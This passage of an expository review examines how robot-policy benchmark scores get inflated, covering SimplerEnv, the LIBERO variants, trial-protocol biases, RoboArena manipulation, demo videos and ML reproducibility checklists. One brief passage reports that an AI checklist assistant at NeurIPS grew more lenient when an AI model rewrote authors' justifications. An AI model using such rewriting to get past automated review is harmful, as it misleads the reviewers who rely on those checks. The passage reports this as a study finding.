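For many policies, SimplerEnv tests whether training on recordings of a real robot carries over to a simulation. But its rules don't restrict the training data, so a team can avoid this difficulty by training in the simulation itself.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an extreme example. SimplerEnv's test has four tasks, each with 24 fixed starting arrangements. For every arrangement, the team recorded five scripted demonstrations in the simulator, moving the objects by up to 2.5 millimetres in each direction and rotating them by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task.

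Together, the four small policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, or 94.8%. X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and much broader training, had a reported score of 92 of 96, or 95.8%. The small policies' training data consisted of near-copies of the test, much like the photos in the cup example, so coming within one trial of X-VLA does not show that they are nearly as capable.

This showed that such a score is possible, but it wasn't a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had adjusted their demonstration software to work on these arrangements. They propose that SimplerEnv either restrict the training data or require each team to report how close its data are to the test. The diagnostic doesn't apply to the other four benchmarks, whose official training data already cover the test conditions or come close to them.

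### Two harder versions of LIBERO

LIBERO's test tasks are nearly the same as its training tasks. The instructions, objects and surroundings are identical, and only the starting positions change slightly, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO*. Their version of the benchmark changes the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings.

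OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 all scored above 90% on the original benchmark, but their scores often fell to nearly zero when objects moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite when objects had moved. In some examples, a robot made almost the same movements whether it was told to pick up salad dressing or given the instruction "xxx", and it reached for the bottle's usual place even when the bottle was missing.

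*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested robot policies under seven kinds of change to the LIBERO benchmark. Moving the camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the robot's starting pose cut it to 6.6%. Changing the lighting cut it only to 79.6%. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one on the Object suite, but much worse on the Long suite.

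Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorisation. The experiments with nonsense instructions and missing objects support this, but the drops in success rate are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus test policies in situations outside the range of the training data. A policy that has seen a table from only one angle may fail from another because it generalises poorly, even if nobody has tuned it to the benchmark. The CALVIN experiment is better evidence of overfitting because the new positions stayed within the training range.

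Researchers need to know whether a robot fails because it generalises poorly or because its developers tuned it to the test. More varied training data would help with poor generalisation but would not stop people from tuning to a test. The cause may matter less to a buyer, since a robot that fails whenever someone bumps its camera is of little use either way.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object, then recording where the gripper first closed. Five policies almost always went to where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

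Zhang and colleagues then kept the scene unchanged but asked for a different object. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, ignored the new instruction and went to the original object's location. The π0 family mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. So some policies do use the instruction, but they use it to recall a location from training.

In π0.5, this habit seems to compete with a real ability to find objects. Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movements but left the image route open. By a stricter count, the policy then reached the moved object in 64 of 200 trials, up from 29. When they blocked the image route, the policy never reached the object. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised the success rate on LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, without further training.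 "Memorisation" therefore fairly describes much of π0.5's behaviour, but not everything it can do.

### Scores on LIBERO-Plus in late 2026

Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, report results for more than 20 policies, mostly from other papers. These four show how little the original benchmark reveals near the top of its range:

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO |
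|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT2 | 99.4% | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| OpenWAM-α | 99.3% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Flex-π | 98.5% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 84.4% | 58.6% |

CogACT2 and OpenWAM-α are almost tied on LIBERO but 25 points apart on LIBERO-Plus. π0.5 has the lowest LIBERO score of the four and the second-highest on LIBERO-PRO. The LIBERO-PRO column averages results across four kinds of change, so it can hide serious weaknesses. π0.5 averages 58.6%, but in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues it scored only 16.6% on the Object suite when objects were moved.

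A LIBERO-Plus score also depends on what the policy trained on. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CogACT2 on the benchmark's training data, which may include examples of the same kinds of change that the test uses. Policies trained only on the original LIBERO face a harder test. Three of these are PLaW-VLA, ABot-M0 and OpenVLA-OFT, which is the older reference. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) gives the scores for PLaW-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed*.

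| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | PLaW-VLA | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9% | 73.5% | 60.8% |
| Camera | 56.4% | 41.5% | 65.7% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 89.9% | 79.1% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 55.2% | 90.2% |
| Instruction | 79.5% | 75.7% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| Background | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| All changes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Models trained only on the original tasks have improved, but unevenly. PLaW-VLA handles a new starting pose far better than OpenVLA-OFT, but it does much worse with a moved camera or a noisy image. *Leap-VLA* (2026), also trained only on the original tasks, reports 69.2% overall, with 80.4% at the easiest difficulty level and 53.3% at the hardest.

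Researchers can tune policies to a harder benchmark just as they did to the original. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on LIBERO-Plus helps with other changes. It kept LIBERO's tasks but altered the robot's hardware and setup in 11 ways, including camera position, camera-to-arm calibration and control-loop speed. The average success rate across eight policies fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle severity level and 50.9% at the highest.

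One of the eight was a version of OpenVLA-OFT with further training on LIBERO-Plus. Averaged over all five levels of severity, it succeeded 78.7% of the time with a moved camera, against 59.0% for the ordinary version, so some of what it learned carried over to a separately built test. But when the calibration was wrong, so that the arm moved in slightly the wrong direction, it succeeded 66.3% of the time and the ordinary version 67.3%.

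## Trials on physical robots

In trials on physical robots, people usually set up the scene, stop each trial and score it by hand, and each of their decisions can raise the success rate. In simulation, software does all three and scores trials by a fixed rule.

### One trial from setup to score

Suppose a researcher puts a cup on the table to test the cup-shelving policy. The policy learned from recorded demonstrations, so it will tend to do best when the cup is where it was in the recordings. A researcher who helped record them knows those positions and may choose them without meaning to.

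In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting arrangements, five times each. Policy A succeeded in 72% of trials and policy B in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so from the other two, A must have succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10. If the researchers had tested A only from the three easy arrangements and B only from the two hard ones, A would have had a success rate of 100% and B 50%.

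When testing a robot, laboratories usually leave the lights and cameras as they were during the demonstrations. That is sensible for comparing two policies, but the success rate then applies only to that setup. In the simulated tests described earlier, moving the camera made one policy fail most of the time.

During a trial, a researcher may nudge a cup back into place after it slides out of the robot's reach. This can be a reasonable way to find out whether the later steps work, but the trial is no longer an autonomous success. A researcher who restarts the trial after a failed grasp is also giving the policy two attempts and counting them as one. This is different from a policy dropping the cup and picking it up again by itself, which shows a useful ability.

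Researchers also decide when a trial ends. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute told their operators to end a trial only if the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously, or got stuck. They later rescored the same physical trials using the fixed time limit from their simulator. The policies included some trained only on the task in question ("from scratch") and some first trained on hundreds of tasks ("pretrained").

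| Task | Policy | Operator decides when to stop | Fixed time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | From scratch | 44% | 20% |
| | Pretrained, then trained on this task | 82% | 70% |
| Turn a mug the right way up | From scratch | 84% | 46% |
| | Pretrained, then trained on this task | 88% | 50% |

The stopping rule changed the success rates by 12 to 38 points. It also changed one comparison, widening the pretrained policy's lead on the kiwi task from 38 points to 50. Barreiros and colleagues suggest that extra time helps pretrained policies more because they sometimes do the wrong task before the right one. In these four rows, though, the policies trained from scratch lost at least as many points under the time limit as the pretrained ones.

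Researchers decide whether a trial counts after it has ended. There are good reasons to discard some trials, such as a loose cable or a frozen camera, but they tend to look for such faults after a failure and seldom after a success. A policy that moves violently may also trigger the robot's safety stop, and excluding those trials removes failures that the policy caused.

Finally, someone has to judge whether each trial succeeded. Three members of Kress-Gazit's group watched a robot pour ice into a sink, pause, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. A researcher who knows which policy ran and hopes it will do best can unknowingly settle such doubtful cases in its favour.

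Written success criteria also differ widely. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Of these papers, 98 stated a success criterion, and no two were the same. One paper required the hand to hold an object above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation. In a third, the policy itself determined when it had finished turning an object, and the researchers measured the error at that moment.

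The next table uses invented numbers to show how these decisions can add up. The policy succeeds without help in 25 of 50 attempts.

| Decision | Successes / trials counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every attempt, with no help | 25 / 50 | 50% |
| Discard five failures as hardware faults | 25 / 45 | 56% |
| Restart after a failed grasp, which rescues six trials | 31 / 45 | 69% |
| Nudge the cup back into reach in four more | 35 / 45 | 78% |
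| Accept two cups that fell over on the shelf | 37 / 45 | 82% |

If the researcher gives the baseline the same help, much of this inflation may cancel in the comparison, though 82% is still a poor measure of what the robot can do alone. If only the new policy gets help, it will appear to beat an equally good baseline by 32 points.

### Drift, random order and blind testing

Even a careful researcher can produce a false gap by running all the baseline trials first. Suppose both policies are equally good, but the operator gets better at placing the cups, so the chance of success rises steadily from 50% in the first trial to 70% in the hundredth. The baseline will average about 55% in trials 1 to 50, and the new policy about 65% in trials 51 to 100.

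Lighting can also change during the day, and wear can improve or worsen a robot's performance. A gripper that loosens with use might handle cups more gently or start dropping them.

Some of these changes are large and hard to notice. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of their shirt-folding policies after reorganising the laboratory. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the starting arrangements, but now it failed all eight trials from the same four. If its true success rate were still 65%, a set of eight trials would all fail only about once in 4,400 times. If they had tested a new policy before the reorganisation and the baseline after it, they might have credited the new policy with a large improvement.

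The remedy is to alternate the policies within one session, as with any condition that drifts, and to randomize the order within each pair. If the baseline always goes first, the new policy always runs on a warmer robot, and perhaps on a scene the operator has just practised setting up.

In a *blind* test, the person running the trial doesn't know which policy is in control. This guards against bias in the setup, the decision to stop and the score. An experienced operator may still recognise a policy by the way it moves, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend that the people who gave the demonstrations should not run the tests. They want the designer of the task to write the success criteria and someone else to apply them, because a second person is more likely to notice ambiguous wording.

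### Measures beyond success rate

Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that robot papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of trials, the starting conditions or the definition of success. Such papers also rarely describe how the robot failed. They recommend adding several other measures, the simplest of which is a list of yes-or-no questions about the steps of a task. They used one for three policies that had to flip a pancake with a spatula and serve it on a plate:

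| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Picked up both spatulas | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flipped the pancake | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Picked up the pancake | 83% | 71% | 22% |
| Completed the whole task | 83% | 65% | 17% |

Policy C completed the task only 17% of the time, but it flipped every pancake. Almost all its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards, which the success rate alone doesn't show. A researcher who knows this could collect more demonstrations of lifting. Papers should still report the success rate alongside the extra measures, because it shows how often the policy completes the whole task.

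Successful trials can also differ from one another. With the same bowl-pushing policy, a robot finished in 4 seconds in one trial, but in another it hovered over the bowl and took 15 seconds. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measure such differences with a score for how smoothly the robot moves. They also write rules, such as "whenever the gripper touches something, it must be above a certain height". A program checks these rules against the robot's sensor readings and reports whether the robot broke them and by how much.

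Descriptions of failures can show differences between policies that score almost the same. One policy moved an energy bar onto a tray in 13 of 20 trials, and another did so in 14 of 20. The first usually failed because it missed or dropped the bar. The second picked it up every time, but sometimes put it in the wrong place or moved away from the tray.

As with benchmarks, more measures give researchers more results to choose from, so it helps to name the main one before the trials begin.

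### Toyota's protocol

Several of the same people worked on the Toyota Research Institute study, which followed much of this advice. It examined *large behaviour models*, robot policies trained on a large collection of tasks. The team pretrained one on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained it further on single tasks, and compared the resulting policies with ones trained from scratch on the same tasks.

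The researchers ran 50 physical trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, and 200 in simulation. On the physical robots, they organised the trials into bundles:

1. The operator receives a picture of the starting scene, laid over the live camera image, and moves the objects until the two match.
2. One of the policies runs, chosen in random order. The operator doesn't know which one it is.
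3. The operator restores the scene and runs the next policy, until every policy has had one trial.
4. The operator moves on to a new starting scene.

This controls for drift, since every policy runs on each scene at nearly the same time. But operators still sometimes misplaced an object, left one out, or used a similar but incorrect one. The overlay also distorted tall objects, and some scenes are hard to restore, such as one with an apple that the robot has just sliced.

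A second group of people checked the answers for about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds of the project. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure 2.3% of the time, or about once in 50 trials. This is small compared with the chance error in a success rate measured over 50 trials.

Pretraining helped. When the team pooled the tasks, the pretrained policies with further training on the task significantly outperformed those trained from scratch, both in simulation and on physical robots. Results for single tasks were less clear:

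| Comparison by success rate | Tests in which pretraining was significantly better |
|---|---|
| Physical robots, tasks from the pretraining data, usual conditions | 2 of 3 |
| Same tasks, different robot station or new objects | 2 of 5 |
| Physical robots, long new tasks, usual conditions | 2 of 5 |
| Simulation, tasks from the pretraining data, usual conditions | 3 of 16 |
| Same simulated tasks, changed lighting, textures and cameras | 10 of 16 |

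The benefit of pretraining was most visible when conditions changed. Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. On five long simulated tasks, a pretrained policy matched one trained from scratch while using less than 30% of the task's data. On a physical robot setting a breakfast tray, a pretrained policy given 15% of the data did significantly better than one trained from scratch on all of it.

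Without further training on the task, the pretrained model performed significantly worse than the policy trained from scratch in three of the eight physical comparisons and was indistinguishable from it in the other five.

After the tests, Barreiros and colleagues found that their pretraining code had scaled some of the robot data incorrectly. Repeating the physical trials was not feasible, but a smaller test in simulation showed that the corrected model did about as well as the original under usual conditions and better under changed ones. The published results may therefore slightly understate the value of pretraining. The researchers add that choices such as how to scale the data often matter more than a new architecture, which makes it easy to credit a gain to the wrong cause.

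Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. They note on the project's website that with 50 trials, a 95% confidence interval is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide. Most of their own single-task comparisons under usual conditions in the table were inconclusive, even with 50 or 200 trials per policy.

The intervals leave out the variation between training seeds, which would have taken a great deal of extra training and testing to measure. The pooled result draws on policies for many tasks, so one lucky training run is unlikely to explain it.

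### How many new objects?

Robotics researchers often claim that a policy works on "unseen objects". The strength of this claim depends on how many different objects they tested, and repeating trials with the same few is no substitute for testing more objects.

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time with half of all mugs and 30% of the time with the other half, perhaps because their handles are too small for the gripper. Its average for mugs in general is 60%. A researcher who tests one new mug 50 times will measure the success rate for that mug quite precisely and will report something near 90% or near 30%. If the researcher picks the mugs at random, the standard error for the average over all mugs is

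√(*v*/*m* + *w*/*n*)

where *m* is the number of mugs and *n* is the total number of trials. Here *v*, the variance between mugs, is 0.09, and *w*, the average variance between trials with the same mug, is 0.15.

| New mugs | Trials per mug | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30.5 points |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 14.5 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 13.5 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.9 points |

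Running 500 trials instead of 50 with the same five mugs reduces the error by only one point, while spreading the original 50 trials over 50 mugs halves it. The mugs also have to differ in ways that affect the robot's performance. If the handle is what makes the task difficult, five colours of one model are little more informative than a single mug.

The Toyota team tried at least five new versions of each key object, which is better than one but still few for a claim about mugs in general. The comparison between policies is more reliable than either policy's success rate, because both policies faced the same objects and a mug that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

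Researchers must also show that the objects are new. This is easy when they recorded all the training data themselves and much harder with large public collections. Barreiros and colleagues write only that they believe their new objects did not appear in the pretraining data. They also chose which kinds of change to test after informal trials with earlier models, and avoided changes that would have made too many trials fail. This made the tests better at revealing differences between the policies, but the success rates are weak evidence of how the robots would cope with harsher changes.

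### RoboArena

The Toyota protocol requires one organisation with many similar robots and trained operators. RoboArena, a leaderboard discussed earlier, divides the work among volunteers, who don't have to reproduce each other's scenes. Atreya and colleagues started it with seven universities that owned the same type of robot arm.

A volunteer requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and hides their names. The volunteer arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The volunteer then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which policy was better and why. A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking, allowing for differences in task difficulty.

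The first study collected 612 comparisons. To check the ranking, volunteers also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed with the full results much better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because its comparisons were part of the full results, while the conventional test used other scenes and tasks. It is still good evidence that a varied set of scenes can rank general-purpose policies well. RoboArena is less suited to explaining why one policy wins, since the volunteers change many things at once.

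To attract volunteers, RoboArena gives a team one credit for each comparison it runs, and the team can spend these credits on having its own policies tested. Many evaluators therefore also have a policy in the ranking. Atreya and colleagues expected blind testing by many laboratories to limit any one team's influence, but acknowledged that they had not studied evaluators who deliberately tamper with results.

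In June 2026 Karl Pertsch, one of RoboArena's creators, announced that the maintainers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" over the previous few weeks, partly thanks to reports from other roboticists. He said they had taken steps to protect the benchmark (Pertsch 2026, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). Chris Paxton explains in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that some teams that had volunteered to evaluate policies often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

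Unfinished comparisons can bias a ranking even if every submitted result is honest. Suppose two equally good policies meet 100 times, and each wins 50. If an evaluator quits 25 of the first policy's losses before submitting them, that policy's record will show 50 wins and 25 losses, a win rate of 67%. Paxton doesn't say which comparisons the teams abandoned, so the size of any such effect is unknown. A team might also abandon comparisons because its robot broke down. The original system automatically cancelled any evaluation that ran past a time limit, which made a deliberate exit look much like a lost network connection.

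Blinding should make this kind of selection harder, since the evaluator doesn't know which policy is losing. But the entrants host their own policies, so a team could check whether its server was active during a trial, or recognise its policy's movements.

The leaderboard now marks policies that have few results. Readers can see which scores are uncertain, but the mark doesn't correct a bias, and a policy may have few results simply because it is new. Publishing each team's completion rate would address the problem more directly, as would recording the first policy's result before the second one runs. Paxton points out that NVIDIA avoids this particular risk on RoboLab by running every test itself, which means it includes far fewer policies.

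### Demonstration videos

Many people judge a robot from a video without ever seeing a results table. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns that such demonstrations fall well short of proving that a robot can do the task reliably. Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that people who see a humanoid robot dance assume it can do everything a human dancer can. He added that many start-ups take advantage of this assumption when raising money.

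A video can exaggerate a robot's ability in several ways without any faked images:

- **Playback speed.** One of Toyota's tasks, coring and slicing an apple, takes the robot up to three minutes. At four times normal speed, it would take 45 seconds and look almost as quick as a person.
- **Remote operation.** A person may be steering the robot from outside the picture. The video then shows what the hardware can do with a human in control, and nothing about the policy.
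- **Number of takes.** A policy that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten takes.
- **A rehearsed scene.** The team may have recorded hundreds of demonstrations with these objects on this table. A viewer can't tell whether the robot would manage with a different cup.

Cuts in a demonstration video can hide a person resetting an object between steps. Even a video accurately labeled as autonomous and at normal speed may show the robot's fortieth attempt, with the earlier ones left out.

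A video can still be useful evidence. An uncut recording of an autonomous trial proves that the robot can do the task at least once in that scene, which matters when nobody has done it before. It also shows details that a success rate omits, such as whether the robot places a cup gently or drops it, and what the researchers counted as a success. Recordings of failures are especially informative. On their website, Barreiros and colleagues label their apple-slicing clip as an autonomous evaluation trial at normal speed. Another clip shows, side by side, a pretrained policy and one trained from scratch setting the breakfast tray.

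A video supports a claim about reliability only if it shows many attempts and the researchers decided which ones to include before seeing the results. Twenty successes in a row would then imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 86% in that scene. They are much weaker evidence if the team filmed all week and published its best streak.

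## Vague reporting and missing details

Many of the shortcuts described so far would do much less harm if authors disclosed them. If a paper reports only that "our policy succeeds 82% of the time", readers don't know to allow for the luck involved in picking the best of twenty checkpoints. Loose wording can also make an accurate number sound better than it is.

### Six vague claims

The numbers in these examples are invented.

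| Vague version | Version that readers can check |
|---|---|
| "Up to 40% better than the baseline" | "Success rose by 3 points on average over ten tasks. The largest gain was 12 points, from 30% to 42%, and three tasks got worse." |
| "A 50% improvement" | "Success rose from 2% to 3%, which is one extra success in 100 trials." |
| "75 ± 2.2" | "75 ± 2.2 (standard error over five training seeds)" |
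| "Significantly outperforms the baseline" | "Success was 7 points higher on the same 200 arrangements (95% interval 1 to 13 points, paired test, p = 0.03)." |
| "Generalises to new environments" | "With three new cups on the training table, success fell from 80% to 52%. We did not change the table or the camera." |
| Results for nine of a benchmark's ten tasks, with no explanation | "We left out the tenth task because the simulator crashed for both methods." |

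"Up to" introduces a maximum, so it exaggerates the typical gain in the same way as reporting the best of many runs. A relative gain can also mislead, because it looks impressive when the starting score is tiny. Raising a success rate from 2% to 3% increases successes by 50% but reduces failures by only about 1%, from 98% to 97%. Relative changes can still be useful. If a robot used to drop 2 cups in 100 and now drops 1, its owner will care that breakages have halved. But readers need the rates before and after the change to judge how much it matters.

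Authors who use "significant" in its everyday sense of large or important can write "large" instead. "Generalises" could mean anything from working with a cup of a different colour to working in a different kitchen, so authors need to state what changed and what stayed the same.

Krishnamachari advises researchers to report secondary measures, such as running time and memory use, whether or not they favour the method. Krishnamachari also contrasts a weak and a strong way to report a comparison of two job schedulers. The first scheduler runs jobs in order of arrival, and the second always runs the job with the least work left. In the weak version, the second scheduler "improves mean latency by 60%". Someone choosing a scheduler couldn't tell whether that figure reflects a real advantage, one lucky seed or an unrealistic workload. The strong version gives results from 30 seeds at each of four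 levels of load. The second scheduler cut the average completion time by 63% (6 units of time) at the lightest load and 92% (71 units) at the heaviest, but its advantage shrank with a different mix of job sizes.

A claim can also be too vague for any result to contradict it. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI papers seldom state a hypothesis. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17 of 400 conference papers from 2013 to 2016 stated a hypothesis, and 4 made a prediction. Without a prediction, authors can fit the claim to whatever the experiments show.

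### Details that readers need

Each missing detail hides a particular kind of inflation.

| Missing detail | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | How much of the gap could be luck |
| How the authors chose the reported run | Whether test results influenced the choice |
| Tuning ranges for every method | Whether the baseline got equal effort |
| Prompts and rules for reading answers | Whether a low starting score comes from the model or the evaluation |
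| Software versions | Whether a different result on a rerun comes from the method or from changed software |
| Rules for excluding trials or examples | Whether the authors discarded mainly failures |
| Raw outputs | Whether a paired test or another scoring rule would change the conclusion |

Papers on physical robots need a few more, such as who stopped each trial and when.

Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers from their text, without consulting the original code, and succeeded with 162 of them, or 64% (*Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, The Gradient). *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that the success rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. This suggests that authors often knew the missing details but had not written them down, though authors with sounder papers may also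 have been more willing to help.

### An audit of software-defect prediction

*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detail papers report when they train models to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. The audit randomly sampled 101 of an estimated 1,585 papers, about 20 from each year from 2019 to 2023. Two people read each paper and answered 27 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it identified its data and whether others could obtain them. The paper's reproducibility score was the share of "yes" answers.

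Scores ranged from 0.04 to 1.0, with a median of 0.52, and 42 papers scored below 0.5. The audit also found that:

- 67 papers identified or linked their data clearly, but only 19 linked their analysis code.
- 24 of those 67 had at least one broken link.
- 32 of the 83 papers with repeated measurements showed how much the results varied.
- 46 papers used statistical significance tests, and 28 of those corrected for running several tests.
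- 24 papers did not test their models on separate data, and in 7 more the auditors couldn't tell.

The number of problems per paper did not fall over the five years, and more-cited papers were not clearly better. Because the sample was random, the results are good evidence about this field, though not about machine learning in general. A paper with a low score may still have correct results, and Destefanis and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments may have been better designed than they could tell from the text.

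### Why released code may not reproduce a table

Papers with public code seem easier to reproduce. Coakley and colleagues cite a study that reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data, but only 5 of 15 with open data alone. Because the first rate is based on only seven papers, its 95% interval runs from about 49% to 97%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports that another team reproduced only 2 of 8 language-processing papers with open code and data.

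Authors sometimes release a trained model and the code to run it, but not the training code. Other researchers can confirm the model's score but can't find out what data it was trained on or how many training attempts came before it. The public code may also lack steps that raised the published score. Two common ones are *ensembling*, which combines several models, and *test-time augmentation*, which combines a model's predictions for several altered copies of the same input.

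Hicsonmez and colleagues say they have seen papers on dividing images into labelled regions that use undisclosed tricks to lead a benchmark whose answers are hidden, while the basic method gives fully reproducible results on a different, public dataset. A reader who reruns the public experiment will get the reported numbers and may wrongly assume that the benchmark result is equally sound.

Code can also print a correct table without repeating the experiment. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe a paper whose authors said to assemble a table from saved results. AI agents that followed those instructions did not rerun the experiments. An agent without the instructions traced the numbers to the code that had generated the data. Its recalculated table matched the published one, but the code used a different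 threshold from the one in the paper.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, drawn from 72 papers. They searched problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and 171 published reproduction attempts, each covering a single paper. They counted only differences that meaningfully changed the method or experiment, not ordinary bugs or default settings that a user could change. In one example, the paper describes a network that scales and shifts its internal signals by learned amounts, but the code first squeezes both amounts into the range from 0 to 1.

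In 55% of the mismatches, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, the code included an important step that the paper didn't mention, or lacked one that the paper described. About half of the mismatches involved the core algorithm or the training loss.

The collection can't show how common mismatches are, because Baumgärtner and Gurevych looked where people had already reported problems. Researchers other than the paper's authors wrote some of the GitHub code. Still, the 171 reproduction attempts alone produced 50 confirmed mismatches, so mismatches are probably not rare. The best language models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real cases. Both are well behind today's strongest models.

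### What conference checklists ask

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and AAAI, a broader AI conference, followed in 2021. NeurIPS authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a sentence or two of justification. Under the instructions, reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the organisers will reject papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. Reviewers see the answers, and the final checklist appears with the paper.

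Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, list the 15 questions that NeurIPS used in 2024. For several of them, authors must say whether they specify the data splits, the hyperparameters and how they chose them, whether they report suitable error bars, and whether they describe the computing resources. NeurIPS does not require authors to release code. Under its 2026 guidelines, reprinted in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), authors can instead provide detailed instructions, access to the model or other means of reproducing the results, but reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" to the reproducibility question.

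Coakley and colleagues compared the original AAAI and NeurIPS checklists on seven details. Both checklists covered code, datasets, hardware and experimental settings. Only AAAI's covered pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm) and software versions, and only NeurIPS's covered how authors had split their data.

### Whether the answers are accurate

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Someone who made up the results could fill it in as easily as anyone else.

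There is little direct evidence on how accurate authors' answers are, but Dong and colleagues provide some. They checked 36 accepted papers before publication at the 2026 STAI-X conference. For each of 133 tables and figures, authors stated which script would reproduce it, how closely the numbers should match and how long the script would take. An AI agent spent up to 30 minutes checking each item, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise.

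The reviewers raised 20 problems in ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, and nine of those were in one paper. Its authors admitted that several scripts they had listed as available were not there. In three of the 48 cases where the code ran, the output was incomplete or did not match the paper. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 problems, some without a full reproduction.

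The audit found nothing that the authors had to fix in 26 of the 36 papers. But it may have missed some errors, because limits on time or resources prevented a full check of 68 items. The authors also knew they were filling in the form for a code check, which may have made them more careful than authors who don't expect anyone to run their code.

At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an AI assistant that compared their checlist answers with the text of the paper. Authors submitted 234 papers, and 35 survey respondents described specific changes they planned to make. Of the 52 who commented on problems, 20 complained of inaccurate feedback. The assistant was also easy to fool, because it became more lenient when an AI model rewrote the authors' justifications. It didn't run code, so it could check only what authors claimed to have done.

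### Whether reporting improved

Coakley and colleagues used a language model to look for their seven details in 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the share of experimental papers with at least five of the seven rose from 8% to 43%, and the share that linked to code rose from 13% to 69%. Only 1.7% had all seven in 2024. The software recorded only whether a detail was present, so a link to half of the code counted as much as a link to all of it.

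Most of this improvement began before the checklists. The researchers compared the yearly rate of improvement for each detail at each conference before and after the conference introduced a checklist or, in one case, an optional statement. The rate increased in 15 of 35 comparisons, no more than chance would produce. The clearest exception was at NeurIPS, where the share of papers describing their hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the change and 11.7 points a year after it.

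This is only weak evidence that checklists don't work. One conference had just two years of data after it introduced its checklist, and if most papers already included a detail, the share reporting it had little room to rise faster. Nobody knows how reporting would have changed without the checklists.

Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences they examined.

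### Reasons for leaving details out

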